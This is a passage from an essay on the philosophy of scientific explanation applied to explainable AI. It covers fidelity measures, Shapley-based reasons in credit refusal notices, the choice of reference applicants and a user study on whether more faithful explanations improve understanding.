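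Lewis lists seven ways an act of explaining can go wrong. The information may be false, there may be too little of it, or the explainer may have had no good reason to believe it. The other four faults concern the recipient. She may know the information already, she may want to know about a different part of the history, she may be unable to take it in or to believe it, or she may start with a mistaken belief that the explainer fails to correct.

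Lewis remarks that the list would apply equally well to telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network. A visitor can get an incorrect timetable, the names of stations she already knows, or more detail than she can follow. He concludes that there is no special pragmatics of explanation, meaning a study of how explanations in particular depend on the people who use them.

This means that an explanation's appeal cannot make up for its being false. Lewis imagines a man who thinks that a good explanation of any current event must reveal a CIA plot. If the CIA was involved, a speaker should tell him so, because it is true and it is what he most wants to know. If the CIA was not involved, the speaker should tell him that. Claiming that it was would have no merit at all, not even a small merit outweighed by the falsehood. By the same reasoning, the bank's letter blaming the applicant's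 income is no better an explanation for being easy to believe.

Lewis does allow the question to make a large difference. If someone asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he can answer that Monash University invited him. He can't answer that he likes places with good philosophy and plenty of trains, because that would also have helped cause a visit to any of the others. Some contrasts can't be explained at all. An atom of radon-222 has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days. If it decays, a physicist can describe the causal history of the decay, but nothing in that history explains why the atom decayed *rather than* staying intact, because the history would have been the same if it had stayed intact.

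### Explanations in the world

For Lewis, an explanation can be an act of telling or a piece of information. The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver go further and hold that the explanation is the structure in the world that the information is about. On this view, the ice and the bald tire explain the crash even if nobody ever knows about them. A sentence or a diagram is an explanation only in a derivative sense. It can be false or confusing, unlike the structure itself, and it is good if it represents the right causes or mechanism.

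Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, calls this the ontic conception. He contrasts it with the epistemic conception, which treats explanations as arguments, as Hempel did, and the modal conception, which holds that explanations show that an event had to happen. The modal conception seems to allow only deductive explanations. Salmon considers this untenable because there is strong evidence from physics that some events happen by chance.

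Salmon also needs to say which structures are causal. *The Scientific Image* (van Fraassen, 1980) describes Salmon's answer. A car moving along a road is a causal process because, if it scrapes a wall, it carries the mark from then on. The car's shadow is not, because its shape changes when it passes over the wall but returns to normal afterwards. This suggests a solution to the problem of asymmetry, because the tower blocks the light but the shadow has no effect on the tower.

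One of van Fraassen's objections is that a car that never hits anything is still a causal process, so Salmon has to say that it *would* carry a mark if it hit something. In van Fraassen's view, the truth of statements about what would have happened depends on context. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked whether Verdi and Bizet would have been French or Italian if they had been compatriots. The question has no answer until someone decides which facts to hold fixed.

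Van Fraassen also thinks that many scientific explanations are not causal in Salmon's sense, such as those that use Boyle's law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas at a single moment. Lewis considers a similar case, in which a star stops collapsing because any denser state would violate a law of quantum physics, and not because anything pushes back. He replies that this is still information about causes, namely that the stopping had none beyond those of the collapse. His reply preserves the thesis that all explanation of events is causal, but it stretches the meaning of "causal", since the explanation here seems to be the law, which isn't a cause.

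### Van Fraassen on why-questions

Van Fraassen's own theory starts from the question. A why-question, he proposes, consists of three things:

- the topic *P*, which is the fact that someone wants explained;
- the contrast class *X*, which is a set containing the topic and its foils;
- the relevance relation *R*, which determines what sort of reason would count as an answer.

The relevance relation can vary even when the topic and the foils stay the same. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, because the father presumably wants to know somebody's reason for turning the light on, such as that the family is expecting company. But if the two are rewiring the house and the father is worried about a short circuit, the son has given the right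 kind of answer. In both cases the topic is that the light is on and the foil is that it is off.

A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Someone who gives this answer claims that *P* is true, the other members of *X* are false, and *A* is true. "Because" means only that *A* is relevant in the sense that *R* specifies.

A question arises for speakers only if the theories and facts they accept imply that its topic is true and its foils are false, and leave at least one relevant answer open. For example, if the bank approved the applicant's loan, nobody can explain why it refused her.

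#### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen wrote a short story to show that a change of context can reverse the asymmetry. The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower approaches. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier answers that he built the tower in 1930 to honour Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. Given that height, the sun's course and the laws of trigonometry determine the length of the shadow. Here the height of the tower explains the length of the shadow, as one would expect.

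That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, and the tower marks the place. It had to be so high because he had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. If she is right, the shadow helps explain the tower's height.

The story supports less than van Fraassen wants. The maid explains the tower's height by the shadow the Chevalier *intended* it to cast, and his wish for that shadow came first and caused him to build the tower that high. Van Fraassen himself describes the change as a shift from one sort of cause to another, in this case a person's desires. Lewis and Salmon could therefore accept everything the maid says without changing their theories. A better test would be a natural cliff whose shadow falls on the same terrace. Nobody chose the cliff's height, and it is hard to think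 of any context in which the length of its shadow would explain that height.

#### Grading the answers

Van Fraassen proposes judging a relevant answer by how probable it is given what the speakers accept, how far it favors the topic over the foils, and how it compares with other possible answers.

An answer can favor the topic without making it more probable. In a numerical example with 1,000 possible outcomes, the actual outcome and nine others each have a probability of 9.9% before the answer, and the remaining 990 share 1%. After the answer, the actual outcome has a probability of 9% and each of the others about 0.09%. The answer makes the actual outcome slightly less probable but leaves it almost 100 times as likely as any rival.

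He illustrates the comparison with other answers with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Janet was rejected, and her being a woman seems to explain why. But within each department the rates for men and women were about the same, and women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Once someone knows that Janet applied to the history department, knowing that she is a woman does not change the probability that it rejected her, so the department is the better answer.

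Most of this grading depends on facts about admissions rather than on who asked. But anyone who already knows that the university rejected Janet gives her rejection a probability of 1, and no answer can raise it. The grader must therefore use only part of the knowledge in *K*, and the audience matters here because van Fraassen says that context determines which part. He admits that he can say little about how it does so, and that he has less confidence in these tests than in his theory of questions.

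#### What an omniscient being would know

An omniscient being could know Lewis's "whole explanation", but van Fraassen denies that such a being would have a complete explanation of anything. No why-questions would arise for it if it had no particular interests, and if it had some, its questions would depend on context as much as anyone's. It would have all the information needed to answer any question, but he does not count this information as an explanation in itself, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an extract from the same book, he concludes that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, whereas description relates only a theory and a fact.

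Van Fraassen's best evidence is an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician might give the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Lewis would say that all four belong to one causal history. Van Fraassen replies that in a sense they do not combine. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says that the accident might have been avoided with less shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the same of better brakes.

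Both claims can be true of the same accident, even though nobody can vary a thing and hold it fixed at the same time, and someone who wants to prevent the next accident should believe both. In the example about Verdi and Bizet, by contrast, "both French" and "both Italian" exclude each other. Hanson's example shows that the choice of a cause depends on who is choosing, which Lewis accepts, but it does not show that the truth of each answer also depends on who is choosing.

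### Could anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argue that van Fraassen's theory allows far too many explanations. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out the objection in order to answer it. It runs as follows:

1. A statement is relevant to a question if it bears the relation *R* to the topic and the contrast class.
2. The formal definition of a question puts no restriction on *R*.
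3. Take any two true statements, *A* and *P*, and choose foils for *P* that are all false.
4. Let *R* be a relation that *A*, and no other statement, bears to *P* and its foils.
5. Then "*P* because *A*" is a direct answer to a why-question, and the only one.

In this way, "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" could be the only explanation of why the bank refused the applicant.

Kitcher and Salmon's own example is less artificial. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, the foils are that he died on other days of that year, and *R* is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then be a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the question, because astral influence is not a relevance relation in current science.

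Without a restriction on *R*, van Fraassen's tests are too easy to pass, even for the astrological answer. As it stands, that answer should fail to favor the topic, because physics and medicine do not make Kennedy's death on that day any more probable given the position of Mars. But an astrologer can add a clause: "Mars was in that position, and either it was not or Kennedy died on November 22." The amended answer is true, because both halves are true, and it logically implies the topic, so it would get full marks for favoring.

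Lloyd and Anderson, crediting the philosopher Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen does restrict *R*. They quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are scientifically relevant, and context can select only from those. Astral influence is not among them, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy just as Kitcher and Salmon do.

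This is a fair reading of the passage, but van Fraassen is not consistent. When he introduces the relevance relation later in the chapter, he allows it to include even witches' spells, arguing that evaluation comes afterwards. Kitcher and Salmon are therefore right about the formal definition, and Lloyd and Anderson are right that he had the means to repair it.

#### What the repair costs

Kitcher and Salmon anticipate the repair and claim that it conflicts with van Fraassen's empiricism. He holds that accepting a scientific theory means believing only that it fits everything observable, not that it is true. If he restricts relevance, they argue, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable facts.

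Lloyd and Anderson answer that he needs only what scientists already accept. They imagine a medical study in which one subject in a group has developed lung cancer. Bill asks why, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane, who accepts the usual biomedical theory, says that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick says that smoking is irrelevant to cancer. He may reject the question if he has good grounds for a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, but not if he got the idea from a tarot card reader.

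So Jane can be justified in answering the question and Dick in rejecting it. Salmon would add that one of them is still wrong, because smoking either contributed to the cancer or did not. To express this, he adopts Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, which contains everything relevant to an event, whether or not anyone knows it. An actual explanation is good to the extent that it gives information about this text.

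Lloyd and Anderson reply that people can read the ideal text only through current science. Scientists who believed in the ideal text would accept and reject the same questions, give the same answers and grade them in the same way as scientists who did not. That is probably correct, but it concerns what people are justified in saying. When researchers discover that an accepted explanation was mistaken, they usually say that it was wrong all along. Salmon's view fits this habit more naturally, but an empiricist can explain it too, since researchers now use the new theory to judge what was relevant in the past.

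### Understanding as the aim

The philosopher Peter Achinstein ties explanation to people in a different way, by treating the act of explaining as the basic notion. On his account, a speaker explains something when she speaks in order to make it understandable, by getting her audience to know that her words correctly answer the question. The intention matters because a speaker can use the same sentence, such as "You missed two payments," either to explain a refusal or to reproach someone.

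Achinstein still separates correctness from quality. An explanation is correct if the answer it gives is true, whoever hears it. Its quality also depends on whether it can produce the kind of understanding that suits the audience.

Lewis thinks that requiring an explanation to produce understanding adds nothing. If understanding an event just means having information about its causes, any explanation that gives such information produces understanding automatically. If it means seeing the causes as simple or familiar, a good explanation should produce it only when the causes really are simple or familiar. But this argument has a gap, because by Lewis's own list, a recipient may be unable to take in the information or separate the part she wants from the rest. A person can also have information without being able to use it, like the applicant with the bank's printout.

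J. D. Trout has a different objection to the appeal to understanding. Scientists and lay people often treat the sense that they understand as a sign that an explanation is good. Trout argues that this feeling comes partly from two well-known biases. Overconfidence makes people think they know more than they do, and hindsight bias makes an outcome seem to have been predictable. Many false theories in the history of science gave their supporters the same feeling. On Trout's view, the feeling indicates real understanding only when the explanation is accurate, so it can't be used to test an explanation's accuracy.

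The experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth support Trout, as does the lending study by Chromik and colleagues. Defenders of understanding reply that Trout's argument applies only to the feeling of understanding. Henk de Regt, for example, treats understanding a theory as a skill, which includes seeing roughly what the theory implies in a new situation without doing the full calculation. An examiner can test this skill without asking people whether they feel they understand.

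The reply succeeds, but it does not make understanding a substitute for truth. A sailor who imagines the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth can navigate by them and predict where they will be at midnight, so she has the skill even though the sphere does not exist. De Regt accepts that people can gain understanding from false theories. Anyone who agrees and also wants explanations to be true must require truth separately.

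Philosophers have extended this dispute to AI. Andrés Páez argues that researchers need an account of what it means to understand a model or a decision before they can say what explanations of it should achieve. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, who write about AI in medicine, treat explainability as relative to a conversation. On their view, something is explainable if the explainer can give the audience in that conversation information from which it can draw the inferences it needs for its purposes.

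### The audience fixes the question, the world fixes the answer

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the choice of a question from the correctness of an answer. The audience chooses the topic, the foils and the kind of reason wanted, but which answers are then correct depends on the facts. If the applicant wants to know which factor led the bank's model to refuse rather than approve her, "the age of your car" is either correct or not, whatever she thinks of it. If her colleague asks a different question about the same refusal, a different answer may be correct.

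This position keeps what is most plausible on each side. It explains why a single event can have several good explanations, and why a true statement can fail to explain anything to the person who asked. It also rules out the astrological explanation of Kennedy's death. Someone may ask about astral influence, but no answer that cites it will be true. Lewis holds something close to this position, and so does van Fraassen, if "the world" means the world as accepted science describes it.

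That qualification is the main point still in dispute. Railton (1989) observes that van Fraassen and Salmon both openly base their theories of explanation on metaphysical views, van Fraassen's antirealist and Salmon's realist. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that the study of explanation can't settle the argument between them, since each side derives from it the conception of objectivity it had already assumed.

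The other camps would object to different parts of the compromise. Salmon and Craver would say that the audience's question selects part of an explanation that already exists, while van Fraassen would say that there is only information until someone asks a question. Achinstein would accept the compromise as an account of correct explanations but not of good ones, because a correct answer that the audience can't follow doesn't serve the purpose of explaining. Lewis would call that a fault in the telling, the same fault as giving a visitor to Melbourne a timetable she can't read.

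## Whether fidelity depends on what an explanation is for

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output, even when all the calculations are correct. If the audience chooses the question and the facts determine the answer, fidelity should be the simplest case, because the relevant facts are the behavior of one program, which anyone with access can run again. Either some of these measures are wrong, or defining fidelity as "how accurately an explanation represents the model" doesn't fully specify what to measure.

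Shanklin and colleagues defend the second answer. They argue that fidelity is a single requirement that leaves several choices open, and that evaluators must justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

### Three choices in every measure

On their analysis, anyone who designs a measure of fidelity has to choose:

- the comparisons, meaning which other inputs to run through the model and how much weight each one gets;
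- the assessment, meaning what result of a comparison counts in the explanation's favor;
- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the results into one score.

Infidelity is the squared gap between the change in the model's score that the explanation predicts and the actual change, averaged over a range of changed inputs.

Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published measures from these three parts. Each rebuilt version ranks any two explanations in the same order as the original. The measures fall into three groups:

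| What the evaluator checks | Measures |
|---|---|
| Whether the attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Whether disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| Whether the named features support the score by themselves, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

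Measures in the same group can still give conflicting results. Suppose that disturbing a feature *raises* the refusal score by 0.2. A rationale that names this feature does worse on comprehensiveness, which improves only when the refusal score falls. It does better on the prediction gap on important features, which improves with any change in the score. Comprehensiveness is the better choice if the rationale is supposed to give reasons for a refusal, since the feature was helping the applicant. A developer who wants to know which features the model is sensitive to would prefer the prediction gap.

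### Competing concepts and measurement error

The disagreement has two other possible interpretations. Researchers might have competing concepts of fidelity, just as two employers who both want a fair hiring system can mean different things by "fair". Or they might mean the same thing by fidelity but measure it with different errors, like two thermometers that give different readings in the same room. In that case, they should find out which measure is faulty.

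Shanklin and colleagues reject the first interpretation because all eight measures apply the same standard of accuracy, which is to check a claim about the model against the scores that the model returns. They reject the second interpretation because their versions reproduce the original rankings exactly. The measures therefore define different quantities, and a more careful calculation would not make them agree.

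Neither argument is conclusive. The framework of Shanklin and colleagues includes only measures that depend on the model's scores, so those measures would be expected to share a standard. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation has a different concept of fidelity, and their measure would not fit the framework. Shanklin and colleagues mention this kind of view and limit their conclusion to the measures they cover. The argument against measurement error also has a gap, because two instruments can respond to different quantities, each of which can be described exactly, and still measure the same thing. A mercury thermometer responds to the volume of a liquid and an electrical one to resistance, yet both measure temperature.

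Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the eight measures, is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features doesn't make one. "A missed loan payment" could mean that it was enough to trigger a penalty, or that the score would have been lower without it. In the earlier example with two missed payments, the first claim is true and the second is false. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly holds that the evidence in an explanation has no meaning until someone interprets it.

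An evaluator can still make measurement errors after settling on the claim to test. If she tries only five changed inputs, for example, her estimate of infidelity will be noisy. But correcting that error would not show whether infidelity was the right measure to use.

### Two reasons for a refusal

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The CFPB's commentary also forbids lenders to omit any principal reason. If one factor, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. If an applicant passes the scoring system and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed.

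These rules require accuracy, but they don't define "principal" or prescribe a method for selecting reasons. The purposes of the notice might guide that selection. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), notices help prevent and identify discrimination and help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. The CFPB withdrew this circular in 2025. In April 2026, it finalized a rule to stop using statistical evidence of unintended discrimination to enforce the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that creditors must still give reasons and still can't treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, which is the kind of discrimination that notices mainly discourage.

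Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method for selecting the reasons for refusing credit. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. To divide the difference, the method uses a version of Shapley values. It changes the reference applicant's factors one at a time to match the refused applicant's, and each factor's share is the average effect of changing it, taken over all possible orders.

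In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each regardless of the other factors. If the reference applicant has none of these problems, the difference to divide among the factors is 9.5.

Changing card use adds nothing if the credit history is long, and 4 if the history is short. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so card use gets a share of 2. The short history also gets 2, by the same calculation.

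| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons would therefore list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose score is at most 6 above the reference applicant's. Reducing her card use would lower the difference from 9.5 to 5.5, and she would get the loan. Correcting only the missed payments would leave the difference at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 7. If the high card use were a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check the one entry whose correction could reverse the decision.

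The Shapley method divides the joint effect into shares to avoid counting it twice. The single corrections add up to 13.5, more than the whole difference between the two applicants, because they include the same 4 twice. But the notice doesn't report shares, and the law doesn't require lenders to calculate them.

Nor is it enough to name the two factors with the largest single corrections. These are the short history and the high card use, and correcting *both* lowers the score by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the two factors in the Shapley notice. The best pair is missed payments and either one of the joint factors, which lowers it by 7. The right notice therefore depends on what it is supposed to tell the applicant:

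| What the two reasons are supposed to be | Reasons named |
|---|---|
| The factors with the largest shares of the difference | Missed payments and inquiries |
| The factors that would help most if she corrected only one | Short history and high card use |
| The pair that would help most if she corrected both | Missed payments and either short history or high card use |

Shanklin and colleagues add that single corrections can miss a factor, as they would with the two missed payments in the earlier example. They conclude that the notice's educational purpose counts against using Shapley values to select reasons but doesn't provide a replacement rule. A lender who uses Shapley values still has to explain why shares of the difference should determine which reasons an applicant sees.

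### The reference applicant as a foil

Asking why the bank refused her *rather than approving her* still doesn't fully specify the foil, because the bank would have approved many kinds of applicant. The reference applicant specifies which kind the bank is comparing her with.

In the example, suppose the bank's model and the refused applicant's file stay the same, but the reference applicant now also has a short credit history, with low card use. A short history alone adds nothing to the score, so the difference is still 9.5. But because both applicants now have a short history, card use gets the full 4. The notice would then list card use and missed payments, which happens to be one of the most helpful pairs.

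Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found that such changes are common in simulated credit data. They compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One group was a random sample, and the other was the people the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The choice of group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Using the imperfect trained model instead of the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

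One of these applicants was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts, and had one account that was seriously overdue.

| | Random sample of narrow passes | Most similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of available credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| People with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of card borrowing to the score difference | −0.07 | 1.14 |
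| Contribution of overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |

People in the random sample had borrowed as heavily as the applicant, so borrowing could not explain the difference. Everyone in the similar group had been overdue on an account, so borrowing was the largest factor in that comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large. Both calculations are correct, and the choice of group is a policy decision for the lender.

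Nair and colleagues also leave the choice open, stating that "any reference point will work" with their method. They mention an applicant with very good values on every factor, one with median values, and the nearest point at which the bank would approve the loan. Another option is the nearest approval point reachable by changing only certain factors, since some are easier to change than others.

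Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the passing score, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. They also cite the CFPB commentary, which suggests comparing her with people at or slightly above the minimum passing score. But the same comment also lets lenders compare her with the average of *all* applicants, so the legal support is weaker than it appears. The argument from the educational purpose is stronger, because someone who narrowly missed approval learns little from a comparison with an ideal borrower.

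### What readers take an explanation to mean

Before Shanklin and colleagues, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) called the requirement of fidelity "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it by considering what people will conclude from an explanation.

Their main case is a two-stage language system. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

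Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was short. The selector has learned that the word "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, so it passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which labels the review negative. The predictor did use only "disappointed", but a reader would wrongly conclude that the system based its decision on this word. If the film had been about Hawaii, the system would have labelled the review positive.

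A selector could even signal its decision through the positions of the words it selects. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to predict such systems' decisions from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. For one system that classified film reviews, the program scored 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the system's design prevented it from doing so.

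Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose "aligned faithfulness", which requires an explanation to describe accurately the steps that led to the decision, and requires those steps to fit the intentions that people will read into them. People might take highlighted words as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything relevant to it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support it. The two-stage systems don't guarantee that either reading is correct. Their alternative classifies the full text, then selects some words, then checks that those words alone would lead to the same classification. This guarantees that the words support the decision, though the system may have relied on others too.

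They argue that someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, so they do not recommend making explanations more plausible instead.

This proposal protects readers from statements that are true but misleading, but it requires knowing what readers infer, and Jacovi and Goldberg worked out the possible interpretations themselves instead of asking readers. Different readers may also infer different things. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" may think a newer car would have got her the loan, while a loan officer knows the phrase only names a factor. Shanklin and colleagues instead ask which interpretation the setting justifies, so they could call the notice accurate even if the applicant misunderstands it. The bank could satisfy both standards by writing out what it means, for example that the car's age was one of the two largest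 factors but a newer car would not have changed the decision.

### Starting from the goal

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers should settle the purpose of an explanation method before designing it. In their proposal, researchers first find out what people need to know and define that need formally, then develop a method and test it on data for which they know the right answer.

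A regulator may ask whether race unduly affects a hiring model's decisions. A physician may ask whether a clinical model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer may ask which features the model doesn't use, so she can remove them. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions.

In one of their examples, a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model subtracts the normal value for the patient's age from the reading. Age alone does not help to predict the disease, but the model needs it to calculate this difference. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable.

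Removing age makes the model's predictions worse, so a removal test supports an explanation that names age as important. A developer who relied on that explanation would correctly keep age in the model, but it could mislead a physician into thinking that older people are more likely to have the disease.

The comparison also determines whether the result depends on age. If someone changes only the age on the patient's record, so that the normal value becomes 120, the result rises to 30. But if the patient had actually been younger, with a normal value of 120, her reading would have been 140 and the result would still have been 20.

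Haufe and colleagues propose that explanation methods used for purposes like diagnosing model faults and making scientific discoveries should give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. They report that many popular methods, including LIME and Shapley values, break this rule.

The rule suits the physician but would be wrong for a lender's notice. The lender would have to disclose a suppressor variable that was a principal reason for a refusal, even though the variable had no association with default. This supports their wider argument that an explanation's correctness depends on what it is used for. They concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people wanted to know, and recommend seeking agreement among experts from different professions.

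### Purpose and opinion

Fidelity can depend on an explanation's purpose without becoming a user-dependent criterion. A user's purpose only helps to choose the claim and the comparisons, and whether the claim is true depends on the model.

In the credit example, it is true that missed payments and inquiries have the two largest Shapley shares, given the first reference applicant, but false that correcting one of them would lower the score more than any other single correction. The applicant, the bank and a regulator can check both claims and will get the same results, whether or not they like the notice. They may disagree about which claim the notice should make, but that disagreement is about the purpose of notices.

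A bare list of factors therefore has no definite fidelity until someone says what the list means, and after that its fidelity is the same for everyone. An explanation's purpose works like van Fraassen's relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason would answer a question but can't make a false answer true.

However, examining the model can only test claims about the model. The physician's question about biological relevance also depends on facts about the disease, which the model may have learned wrongly. The claim must also be precise enough to test. "These factors mattered" could be true of almost any factor unless the bank says how large an effect must be to count.

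A more serious problem is that an explainer could choose the claim after seeing the results. A bank could calculate the reasons for a refusal against several reference groups and send whichever list was least embarrassing. Each list would be accurate for its own comparison, so repeating the calculation would not expose the problem. The bank would have to fix its reference group and its treatment of joint effects before seeing the results, and publish both with its reasons, so that others could challenge the choice. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar risk in research, where developers can make their own method look especially faithful by choosing a measure that suits it.

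## Whether more faithful explanations are better understood

Even if the bank decides exactly what its list of reasons claims, and tests show that the list is accurate, the applicant may understand the decision no better than she would from a less accurate list. Researchers who rank explanation methods by computed scores rarely check whether more accurate explanations improve understanding. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* points out that such rankings assume a higher score means a greater benefit to users.

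It is plausible that explanations with higher fidelity scores are better understood, because people can hardly learn how a model works from an explanation that describes it wrongly. But people may not notice a small error, or may ignore the part of the explanation that contains it. A somewhat inaccurate explanation may also contain enough true information for them to work out the rest.

### An experiment with an invented AI

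Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying fidelity directly. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them wavy lines on unlabelled axes. An AI had supposedly sorted each line into class A or class B. A colored region on the line marked the part the AI had based its decision on, and participants had to predict the class.

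In fact there was no AI. A program drew each line as a random walk of 200 points and added a peak or valley 30 points long at a random place. Lines with an added peak belonged to class A, and lines with an added valley belonged to class B. The random walk produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without the highlighting. The highlighting showed only where it was, so participants still had to discover that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

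Fidelity in this experiment was the overlap between the highlighted region and the true feature. One group saw highlighting that covered the whole feature. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the highlighting left or right so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%, but changed nothing else about it. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's decision after each prediction. They then predicted 20 more decisions without feedback, a task known as forward simulation. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.5.

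| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

The researchers planned five comparisons before collecting the data, with two tests for each. They first tested whether accuracy was lower in the group with less overlap. They then tested whether they could rule out a fall of 0.10 or more, or at least two extra errors in 20 predictions. Without the second test, a failure to find a difference could mean either that there was none or that the study was too small to detect it.

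| Change in overlap | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 0.066 | −0.017 to 0.148 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 0.146 | 0.070 to 0.222 | Lower accuracy |
| 100% to 55% | 0.165 | 0.090 to 0.240 | Lower accuracy |
| 85% to 70% | 0.081 | 0.019 to 0.142 | Lower accuracy |
| 70% to 55% | 0.019 | −0.032 to 0.070 | No fall as large as 0.10 |

The step from 100% to 85% is inconclusive because the interval includes both no fall and a fall of almost three errors in 20. Scores in the group with full overlap varied more than the researchers had expected when they chose the sample size. By the usual calculation, a study would need about 125 people in each group, rather than 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.066.

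Baer and colleagues interpret the flat stretch below 70% as a sign of a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But a steady decline would look much the same. The first two steps lowered accuracy by 0.066 and 0.081, and the 70% group was already only 0.044 above chance, so a third drop of that size was hardly possible. The data rule out a further fall of 0.10, but for the same reason this isn't very informative.

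With full overlap, participants' scores fell roughly into two clusters, one high and one near chance, which the averages don't show. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity therefore seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse at it.

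### Predicting the AI and describing its rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Even in the group with full overlap, only 14 of 51 mentioned the peaks and valleys. Most of the others named something else, such as the overall trend of the line or the position of the highlighting. The 85% group did no worse, giving 17 correct descriptions.

With full overlap, 12 of the 14 people who named the right pattern also predicted at least 16 decisions correctly. But 11 others also reached that score while describing a wrong pattern or none. They may have learned to associate certain shapes under the highlighting with A or B without being able to say so. A short written answer is a rough test of understanding, and Baer and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

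Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated five statements adapted from a common satisfaction scale, and on average across the four groups, none of the ratings correlated with accuracy above 0.24. In the 55% group, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to guesses. In the group with full overlap, 59% agreed.

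Ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy in the group with full overlap (0.28 to 0.43) than in the other groups, where most correlations were near zero. If this holds more widely, ratings are least informative when an explanation is inaccurate, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

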